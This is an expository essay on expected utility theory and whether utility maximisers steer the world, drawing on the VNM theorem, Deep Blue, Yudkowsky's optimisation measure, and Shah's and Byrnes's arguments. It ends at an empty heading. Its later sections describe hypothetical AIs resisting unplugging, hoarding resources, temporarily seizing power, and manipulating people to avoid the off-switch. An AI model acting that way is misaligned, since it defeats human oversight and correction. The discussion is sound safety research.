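# Are expected-utility maximisers usefully modelled as steering the world toward preferred states?

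## Expected utility and the claim about steering

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. It gives every possible outcome a score, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and ranks actions by the resulting average. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as a standard for how people should decide, while economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do decide. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that studies what agents are in general, commonly hold that if we know a system maximises expected utility, we can treat it as a process that pushes the world toward the outcomes it scores highly. On this view, it doesn't matter what the system is made of or whether it has any inner life.

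The view is attractive because, if it is right, a few facts about a machine's preferences would support forecasts about machines nobody has built yet. But it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, and separating them requires defining some terms.

### Outcomes, states and histories

An outcome is one of the ways things might turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the choice. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, without numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it may meet.

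A state is how the world is at one time, and a history is the whole sequence of states and actions over time. "The vase is intact at noon" describes a state, while "Nobody touched the vase all morning" describes a history, and no photograph taken at noon could settle whether it is true. Expected utility theory works equally well with either kind of outcome, since the calculation only requires a number for each outcome.

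Steering is a less flexible concept than expected utility. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, which is close to what most people mean by "steering". A utility function over histories can give a high score to the path itself, down to each movement, in which case the system may not be heading toward any region of states.

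### One choice, with numbers

In a standard illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone going on a long walk can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Here are the three possible outcomes with two different sets of scores.

| Outcome | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
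| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. With the first scores, taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. With the second scores, taking it gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

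Both columns rank the outcomes in the same order, but they place the middle outcome differently. It lies halfway between the worst and the best in the first column, and only a third of the way up in the second. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Because 0.4 falls between a third and a half, the two columns favour different actions, so the ranking alone can't settle the choice. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter, so multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

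This places no limit on which outcomes can score highly. *Expected utility agent*, a short reference entry by Yudkowsky and alexei, lists selfishness, altruism and paperclips as equally admissible values.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. The preferences must meet four conditions, called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

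Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely good or bad prizes. The last axiom, independence, requires that if the agent prefers A to B, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference.

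The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, any outcome in between is as good as some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and p becomes that outcome's utility. For the walker with the first scores, carrying the umbrella is as good as a coin flip between the best outcome and a soaking. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated gamble with its matching gamble. This reduces every gamble to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That probability is the gamble's expected utility, and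 the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher one.

abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, sums the result up as the idea that rational decision making is best-average-case decision making. This is a fair gloss so long as "rational" means no more than obeying the four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were modest about the numbers themselves. They remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose average one may legitimately take.

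Their theorem takes probabilities as given, but most agents outside a casino have no published odds. Leonard Savage, a statistician, later proved a stronger result that derives both a single set of probabilities and a utility function from the agent's preferences among actions. Agent foundations writers call choices coherent if they fit one such pair. Savage's stronger result needs odd assumptions, including that the agent has preferences over imaginary actions that yield the same outcome whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics asked whether any action could bring total bliss for everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity.

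### Computing expected utility, or behaving as if

The theorem shows that an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function. It doesn't show that anything inside the agent calculates expected utilities, so the step from "these choices fit a utility function" to "this agent has a utility function" needs its own argument. The philosopher Lyle Zynda gives one reason for caution, which *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses. Whenever an agent's preferences maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, they also maximise another quantity, calculated from degrees of belief that are not probabilities. As a trivial example, if we double every probability in the umbrella problem, the numbers add up to two, so they can't be probabilities, but the totals they produce rank the actions in the same order. *Realism and representations* examines when two such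 descriptions are different psychological theories and when they are one theory in two notations. The doubled numbers seem to give the same theory in a different notation, but it is less clear whether this is true in general.

The practical difference shows up when conditions change. Suppose two walkers both act on the first set of scores. One does the sum each morning with the day's forecast, and the other habitually takes the umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 50 per cent. With those scores, the sum favours the umbrella exactly when rain is more likely than not, so you couldn't tell them apart from a record of their walks. If both then get a lighter umbrella, the middle outcome rises from 5 to 7. On a day with a 40 per cent chance of rain, the first walker compares 7 for taking the umbrella with 6 for leaving it and takes it, while the second leaves it at home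 out of habit.

An observer can still describe the second walker as a maximiser by deciding after the fact that the light umbrella must be worth no more to her than the old one. But that description did not help anyone predict what she would do.

Economists have long accepted this looser reading. Milton Friedman and Savage wrote in 1948 that they claimed only that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and that it did not matter whether anyone reported doing so. In the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, maximising expected utility is likewise a way of assessing the results of rational agents' decision procedures, and need not be a procedure that any agent follows. Behavioural economists offer their rival models as descriptions of real mental processes, but Moscati (2023) argues in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* that those processes are also too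 demanding for an actual decision maker to carry out.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically regard utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real, while economists regard them as mere representations of preferences. He thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing agents, but that the economists' reading is indispensable for setting standards of choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists about preference, even for people who want everyday psychological explanations of behaviour. The dispute remains open. The case of the two walkers suggests that an as-if description helps forecast what a machine will do somewhere new only to the extent that we have grounds to expect the pattern to continue, and knowing the mechanism is one of the better grounds.

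*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gave the as-if attitude a general form. From the physical stance, one predicts an object's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's example was a chess computer too complicated for even its designers to predict in any other way. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only rationality, perception and action, and not peculiarly human hopes or pleasures. In 1971 he left open whether such systems really have beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981)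 went further, claiming that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, but one can use the method without accepting that claim.

### The steering claim

The best-known statement of the steering claim is *Optimization* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI. Yudkowsky writes that if he thinks an agent is a powerful intelligence, and he knows something about its preferences, he will expect it to "steer reality into regions" that it ranks higher. The more intelligent he thinks the agent is, the more probability he assigns to the outcomes he believes it prefers. He is predicting where the world ends up, not how the agent gets it there.

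The forecast depends on what the agent prefers and how powerful it is. Yudkowsky measures power by how improbable an equally good result would be if someone picked an outcome at random. When nobody knows the preferences in advance, he proposes inferring them from some of the evidence, using them to estimate the agent's power, and then testing both against what happens next. A ranking of outcomes is enough when outcomes are certain, but once the agent faces gambles, the observer needs a utility function, for the reason given in the umbrella example. The observer also needs probabilities, and a cleverer agent may have better ones than the observer does. A sign of this would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better, by its own scores, than the observer expected.

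So the steering model requires an agent with preferences that someone can discover, that stay stable long enough to be useful, and that are about how the world ends up. The axioms don't guarantee any of these conditions, so whether an agent meets each one is a separate question.

The theorem does not show that a utility representation implies steering, because it places no limit on what counts as an outcome. An early commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that, without some restriction on which preferences to consider, one might explain any behaviour as optimising something. A reply in the same thread was that talk of preferences is justified when it makes some outcomes more surprising than others before they happen. This test is sensible, but it is not part of expected utility theory, and many utility functions would fail it.

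One can also ask the converse question, whether competence implies a utility representation. Yudkowsky and alexei write that several theorems suggest it does: an agent that can't be viewed as maximising expected utility must be going in circles, making bad bets or harming itself in some similar way. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. If this is right, training or competition that weeds out waste should push capable machines toward coherence. But they add that humans behave in these ways in several famous experiments and can't be viewed as expected utility agents. Humans have still dammed rivers and gone to the moon, so either their lapses are too small to matter much, or an agent can steer very well without being coherent.

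Another test is whether the model predicts better than its rivals, such as a description of the mechanism or a record of past habits. Dennett illustrated the difficulty with the lectern in his lecture room. If we credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Yudkowsky makes a stricter version of the same demand. A message that states what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the message's own length. Otherwise, calling the system an optimiser has no predictive benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real-life choices.

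The cases address these questions in turn, starting with prediction and a chess program. The chess program is about as easy a test of the steering model as there is.

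## The chess program: predicting a win without predicting the moves

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. A weak player facing such a machine can't predict its next move, since anyone who could do so reliably could play as well as it does. But the player can be nearly certain of losing. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Optimization* to argue that a win for Deep Blue is much easier to predict than the final position or the moves that lead to it.

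In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either player will make the best move he himself can find. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change what he expects on any single move, only what he expects of the result. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov and less on draws and losses. This prediction allows for an enormous number of winning positions, but a vast number of other positions would still prove it wrong.

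His other example, which has no opponent, is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to take different roads. He needs no map or starting point to make this prediction, but the friend must want him to catch the flight, plan competently and know the roads.

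Unlike a chess program's win, the final positions of billiard balls can normally be predicted only by following every collision in turn, and a small error about an early collision ruins the forecast. By contrast, if someone closes a road on the way to the airport, a driver will still head there by a different route, because the driver picks each turn for where it leads.

Early readers objected that a pinball is just as predictable as the friend. Nobody can calculate its path among the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will finish, whereas Yudkowsky could not predict a win from his odds for each of Kasparov's moves without also knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. Another reader suggested blocking the hole. The ball then stops somewhere else, because gravity never pulls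 a ball up a small rise so that it can roll much further down afterwards.

A commenter who knew control theory thought there was nothing strange to explain. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can forecast the room's temperature without forecasting when the heating will come on. This seems right, and it helps the steering model because the pattern doesn't depend on anything mysterious about minds. It also means we can't infer much intelligence from the pattern alone.

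The forecast still depends on judging the system's power correctly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students, after Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. He knew what the program was for but misjudged how good it would get.

We also have to know how far the goal extends. Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's goal only "within the confines of the chess board", and Deep Blue's only outputs were chess moves. Knowing that Deep Blue played to win gives us no reason to expect it to resist someone trying to unplug it.

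### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky sketched his measure of a system's power in *Optimization* and set it out more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preference ordering.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
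4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result.

As a formula, the optimisation power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and 8 of them are at least as good as the one the system reached. That is 1 in 128, or 1 in 2^7, so the optimisation power is 7 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been good enough. Reaching the single best outcome would score 10 bits, the maximum for this set, and a one-in-a-million result in a larger set would score about 20. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real achievements are extremely improbable by this standard. If you shuffled the letters of a book at random, you would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

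When some outcomes are more likely than others, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them. The score then measures how surprising such a good result would be if nothing were steering. It can depend heavily on the probabilities we assign and on how we divide up the possible states. A win against Kasparov scores about 1.6 bits if we treat win, draw and loss as equally likely, but far more if we use the probability that someone picking legal moves at random would beat him.

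Yudkowsky takes a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser is at work. But a commenter pointed out that the score measures the chance of a result at least this good without an optimiser, while the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with an optimiser and without one. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, if a program barely manages a draw against a beginner, we should doubt that it is Deep Blue, however badly a random player would have done.

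### When stating the goal pays for itself

We can't interpret the bits until we know what the system prefers, and we could always choose preferences afterwards to fit the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, and someone could claim that a mind wanted that sequence. To rule out such claims, Yudkowsky requires that stating a system's goal and power shorten the description by more than it adds. This test comes from Minimum Message Length, a formal version of Occam's razor. The claim about the coin flips fails because stating the supposed goal means writing out all 30 flips.

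Suppose a chess program plays 100 games and wins 95 of them. If we have no idea what to expect, we need 100 bits to record which games it won. If we know in advance that it wins about 95 per cent of the time, an efficient code needs only about 29 bits. So stating the program's goal and strength shortens the whole description if the statement takes fewer than about 71 bits.

But "this program wins 95 per cent of its games" also lets us predict a win without predicting the moves, and it doesn't refer to goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. We don't need to say that the coin wants to come up heads, because we can just say that it always does. He therefore also requires that no better description avoids talk of optimisation.

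He thinks attributing a goal to a system is useful when we can disturb the system enough that we can no longer predict its next steps but can still predict the result. If we start a strong chess program from a strange but even position that nobody has ever played, a list of its usual openings is useless, but knowing that it plays to win still lets us predict that it will beat a weak opponent. By contrast, if we turn the coin over with a finger, it stays turned over, so the disturbance changes the result.

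The result of this test therefore depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as one predicts the moving parts of a machine, and so not need to consider human goals. For the rest of us, those goals would still be the best available description. The test is also the usual reply to the objection that every behaviour maximises something. The twitching robot will be a harder case for that reply than Deep Blue is.

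### Slow searches, easy targets and money

In the comments on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that if the measure ignores time and computing resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which means trying every option and keeping the best. That would get the highest score without any cleverness. Readers argued about this again in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). One replied that the score depends on the outcome a system achieves, so a program that is still searching when its time runs out scores nothing. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores.

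To make a forecast, we want to score a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. A chess program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly if it ever finished, but in an actual match it would lose on time.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a harder problem in the same discussion. The size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a gigantic space of options is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope to follow, or if the slopes lead the wrong way. So a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score without being a "powerful mind" in any reasonable sense.

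A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) gave an extreme case that compares two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the possible strings qualify, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the ten million digits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, but the task is much harder.

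Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digits look easy only because we see the short program straight away. They would be the harder problem for a mind that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed. This is true, but few real searchers are that limited. He conceded that some spaces are easier to search than others, and suggested dealing with this by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well.

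Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure averages the agent's rewards over environments drawn from random computer programs. A program that can only print identical digits would score badly, and so would Deep Blue. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, and the scores depend on how much weight each environment gets.

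The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence, on Yudkowsky's account, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A fool with access to an enormous bank account can bring about things that a penniless genius can't. Yudkowsky answered that he reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains, rather than equating it with the number of bits in any one domain. He had suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used.

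Hanson thought this division made little sense and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each of several inputs. Yudkowsky admitted that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, dividing bits by operations gives them equal scores. But the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller, so it is probably better designed.

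Yudkowsky was not convinced that economics could do better, because someone has to decide what each input is worth. Using market prices leaves that decision to whoever sets the prices. If an unfamiliar mind would rather have two processors than one unit of memory, an observer can't easily tell whether it is allocating its resources well or wasting its processors. He allowed that he might have to settle for ranking some minds above others, without giving each a single figure.

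These objections weaken bits as a measure of intelligence more than they weaken the steering forecast. To predict whether a traveller will reach the airport, we don't need to know whether she navigates well or pays for a taxi. The method matters when we want to forecast how the same system will do at a new task. Money helps with many tasks and a talent for printing identical digits helps with almost none, but the score in bits doesn't show which one a system relied on.

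### What a ranking leaves out

Armstrong instead objected that bits measure how hard a solution would be to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits harder to find by chance than the best human plan but only slightly better. He didn't think such an AI would be something to fear.

The measure loses this information because it uses only a ranking. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's measure gives about 0.58 bits in both cases.

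When outcomes are uncertain, the measure can even give a higher score to the wrong action. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel by the same two writers, gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. If the agent does nothing, the three are equally likely. An action's score is the average of the bits for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

| Action | Expected utility | Optimisation power |
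|---|---|---|
| Get the middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Gamble evenly between best and worst | 2 | 0.79 bits |

An expected-utility maximiser takes the certain outcome, even though the gamble scores more bits on Yudkowsky's measure. So this agent can choose well by its own utility function without steering as hard as it could by that measure.

For gambles, Yudkowsky suggested rating a whole plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This would never rate the gamble above the certain outcome, but it requires deciding how to weight the possible plans.

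Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to put utilities into the original formula. They measured how much of the default expected utility, rather than the default probability, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, counting utility upward from the worst outcome on the list. They were unhappy with the result because it depends on what the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. In the example above, reaching the best outcome would score about 0.8 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score to about 1.6 bits.

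John Wentworth showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description of the outcome in a suitable code. However, the bits in that code are units of utility under another name. If we double every utility, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the difference in bits between two actions doubles.

*Optimisation Measures* lists six conditions for a measure of optimisation. The measure should vary continuously. It should not change if we multiply every utility by the same positive number, or if we add the same constant to every utility. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should always score higher. If the agent picks between two actions at random, the score should be the weighted average of the scores for each. The paper adds an informal seventh condition, that the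 measure should be "interesting and not weird", which above all means that it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

Their impossibility result is that a measure satisfies all six formal conditions if and only if it is expected utility itself, with the zero point at the default and some continuous rule for choosing the unit. For instance, we could divide an action's gain over the default by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the three-outcome example, the default expected utility is about 2.33, so the certain outcome scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but we didn't need a new measure to get them. A subtler choice of unit might still turn out to be interesting, so the result doesn't quite prove that nothing better exists, and they call it only moderately strong evidence.

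Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher, proposed dropping the averaging condition. His measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, to calculate how far an action moves the world's probabilities from the default. The action's score is the smallest such change that would have achieved at least the same expected utility, so an agent gets no credit for unnecessary changes. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would restore expected utility to the default level.

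This satisfies the other five formal conditions and seems to capture something about steering. But without averaging, we can't calculate an action's score from the scores of its individual outcomes, as we can with Yudkowsky's measure. Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wondered whether the search was misguided, since utility functions may already be the right way to measure optimisation.

### Trusting a player without knowing the moves

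All these measures compare what happened with some default, and Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, thinks the default is harder to construct than it looks. On the drive to the airport, the passenger can't predict his friend's turns, but he believes the car will arrive on time whichever way it goes. The obvious default, in which the friend turns at random at every junction, doesn't match that belief. To construct it, the passenger has to forget that the driver has a goal while remembering everything else about the car and the city.

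People can often do this easily, but Demski suspects that any general procedure would first have to detect the agent to know what to forget. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), he therefore treats Yudkowsky's measure as a check on agents we have already found, not a way of finding them.

Demski calls the underlying pattern Vingean agency, which is also the title of his 2022 essay. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that a writer can't convincingly portray a character much more intelligent than the writer. An observer can't work out what a Vingean agent will do, but expects that whatever it does will serve its goal. Demski explains this as a kind of trust, which is roughly a willingness to let the system choose for you before you hear what it has chosen.

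A player who wanted to win would gladly let Deep Blue choose the next move on these terms, and this comparison doesn't involve an imaginary player who moves at random. The player does need a reason to trust Deep Blue, and chess offers a long record of games and clear rules about what counts as winning. That record gives the player no reason to trust Deep Blue with other tasks, such as choosing a route to the airport.

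One can trust an opponent in this sense too. If Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason, a weak player playing against it should worry, even if he can't find the threat.

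## The twitching robot: does every behaviour maximise something?

In chess, everyone knows the goal in advance. For most other systems, an observer has to infer the utility function from behaviour, and in 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this is far too easy. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he imagines a robot that constantly twitches but isn't trying to twitch as often or for as long as possible. Shah shows that we can still describe it, and anything else that acts, as a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

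Shah was criticising a short argument for worrying about advanced AI. Incoherent choices are wasteful, so a machine much cleverer than us would have stopped making any that we could spot. We should therefore model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and many people agree that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah objects that the danger comes from machines that pursue goals, and the earlier steps don't show that the machine has any.

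### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy that picks one definite action in each situation, and score whole histories like this:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that follows the policy always produces a history that scores 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1 whatever the probabilities. No history scores more than 1, so the policy is optimal. Any policy with some chance of departing from it along the way has an expected utility below 1.

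Suppose a robot acts twice, each time either twitching or staying still, and a lamp shows red or green in between. Its policy is to twitch first, then twitch again on red but stay still on green. Of the eight possible histories, only twitch–red–twitch and twitch–green–still match the policy, so those two score 1 and the other six score 0. If the chance of red is 0.3, the policies compare as follows.

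| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch, then twitch only on red (the robot's own) | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 | 1 |
| Twitch, then stay still | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 | 0.7 |
| Twitch, then twitch again | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.3 |
| Twitch, then twitch only on green | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 | 0 |
| Stay still, then do anything | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 | 0 |

If the robot had twitched both times instead, we would have given the 1s to different histories, and that policy would have scored highest.

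Shah's version gives one point for each matching action. He credits the idea to earlier work, including *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which uses it more hopefully, to argue that if some histories count as behaviour users want, there is a reward function under which an optimal agent produces only those histories.

One of that paper's co-authors pointed out that Shah's version can go wrong if the robot is able to end the episode. Suppose its policy is to switch itself off at the first step, but to twitch at the second and third steps if it is still running. It earns one point by following the policy, but two by staying on and twitching later. Giving the whole history a single all-or-nothing score avoids this problem.

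### If the robot acts at random

Shah also gives the example of an agent that looks up its actions in a table, where the action for each history was chosen at random. Once the table exists, the agent's policy is fixed, so the construction works as before.

A robot that flips a fresh coin at every step is different, because its policy doesn't pick any one action. If the coin might produce any sequence of twitches, then giving 1 to every history it might produce means giving 1 to every history, which makes every policy optimal. No other choice of scores can make the coin-flipper the only optimal policy. Its expected utility is an average over the fixed policies it might turn out to follow, so at least one of those does at least as well.

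We can avoid this problem by treating the coin as part of the world. The robot then sees heads or tails, just as it saw red or green, and follows a fixed rule about what to do next. When a reader asked how the twitching robot was supposed to work, Shah settled on a random number generator connected to the motors. He said that if the robot broke down and stopped twitching, it must have been maximising a utility function that assigned a value of 1 to breaking at that exact moment.

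### What follows and what doesn't

The construction has no predictive value, because we can't fill in the scores until we know what the robot does in every situation. One of Shah's readers named the result the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

On an ordinary day, the twitching robot and a robot that tries to maximise its lifetime number of twitches both twitch from morning to night. If someone reaches for the plug, the first robot keeps twitching until the power goes off, but the second has a reason to stop them. The second may also want to stockpile spare parts in case it breaks down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent robot of this second kind would be a threat. Both robots have utility functions, so knowing that a system has one doesn't tell us whether it steers the world toward preferred states.

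Shah argues that adding intelligence doesn't help the argument. A robot could contain an excellent model of the world, including information about how to bring about many outcomes, without any of this affecting its motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about robot builders, and the argument he was criticising was supposed to rely only on the machine's intelligence.

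Advanced AI may still have goals. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expected a machine with an explicit, built-in utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. He later came to think that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks with rewards, was more likely to produce powerful AI than he had thought, and this made him more inclined to expect such AI to have goals.

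Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also has content. Shah explains it as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if an agent's preferences are transitive, one ranking describes its choice in every pair. Adding gambles makes the number of choices infinite, yet ten utilities, one for each outcome, still determine them all. The construction loses this advantage, since in the lamp example it uses eight scores to reproduce a policy that can be written in three instructions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise treats expected utility as a trivial description of behaviour when we apply it to whole histories.

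Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed Shah's essay and accepted the theorem, but doubted that Yudkowsky had made the mistake the essay corrects. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as assuming that the agent has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right mathematics for such an agent. The twitching robot has no goals, so it is not a counterexample to that conclusion. Shah thought it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim, since readers were inferring it from his writing.

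Kosoy conceded that the weaker claim is of little use without further constraints, and wanted researchers to look for better assumptions than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. On Kosoy's reading, the steering model needs evidence of goals from somewhere other than the theorem. Competition and training are the obvious candidates, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure toward having goals, as Yudkowsky did in 2026.

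### Scoring only the state of the world

One way to block the construction is to require the utility function to depend only on the final state of the world. If twitching leaves no trace, the room ends up the same whatever the two-step robot does, so no such function can rank its policy above the others. As the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo noticed, we could still call the robot a maximiser by giving every state the same utility. But then every policy is optimal, so we should also require the function to rank what the system does above at least some alternatives.

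With these restrictions, maximising expected utility starts to look like steering. Suppose a robot assigns utility 1 to any state in which a certain door is shut at noon, and 0 to all others. If it maximises expected utility from every starting point, it will shut the door when it is open, leave it alone when it is shut, and remove a wedge someone has put under it, provided it can do these things.

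The construction can still work, though, if the final state contains a record of the past. If the robot's motor keeps a log, a utility function over final states can assign 1 only to states containing the log that the robot's policy would produce. In principle, the positions of all the particles in the room might serve as a log, because physics is largely reversible. So we also need to describe states coarsely, in terms like "the door is shut".

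Wei Dai suggested treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference. Since nothing is likely to care about one exact sequence of random twitches, no utility function over these outcomes can single it out. This seems a reasonable way to rule out the twitching robot, but it relies on an assumption about what the world's optimisers care about, and that assumption isn't one of the axioms.

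Restricting utility to states also rules out many sensible preferences. Shah gives the example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through. She wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made this distinction central to *Consequentialism & corrigibility* in 2021. An agent with preferences over future states judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan is finished, preferably long after. Agents with other kinds of preferences can also care about what happens along the way. Byrnes borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap her onion pizza for pineapple, another cent to swap that for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. If she cares about which pizza she ends up with, she is wasting her money, but if she enjoys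 making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the same behaviour buys her cheap entertainment.

Byrnes is mainly interested in corrigible AI, which doesn't resist when people want to switch it off or change its goals. He thinks that "the humans will remain in control" can't be turned into a ranking of future states. An AI that only wanted humans to be in control eventually could take power from them now and give it back much later. He therefore sketches an AI that rates each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips and whether humans will stay in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. If we knew only that this AI liked paperclips, we would rightly expect more paperclips but might wrongly expect it to fight being switched off.

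A commenter doubted that preferences over histories were enough for this. Byrnes had suggested a ranking in which it is best if nobody presses the off-switch, second best if someone presses it and the AI stops, and worst if someone presses it and the AI carries on. The commenter replied that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. People want the switch to work if they press it, and a history in which nobody presses it doesn't show whether it would have worked.

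Byrnes nevertheless says there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about future states will be better at bringing them about than one that also cares about other things. But he thinks an agent can have both kinds of preferences and still be very capable, as humans are. So when we assume that a machine's utility function is only about final states, we are already assuming much of the steering claim.

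### The shortest good prediction

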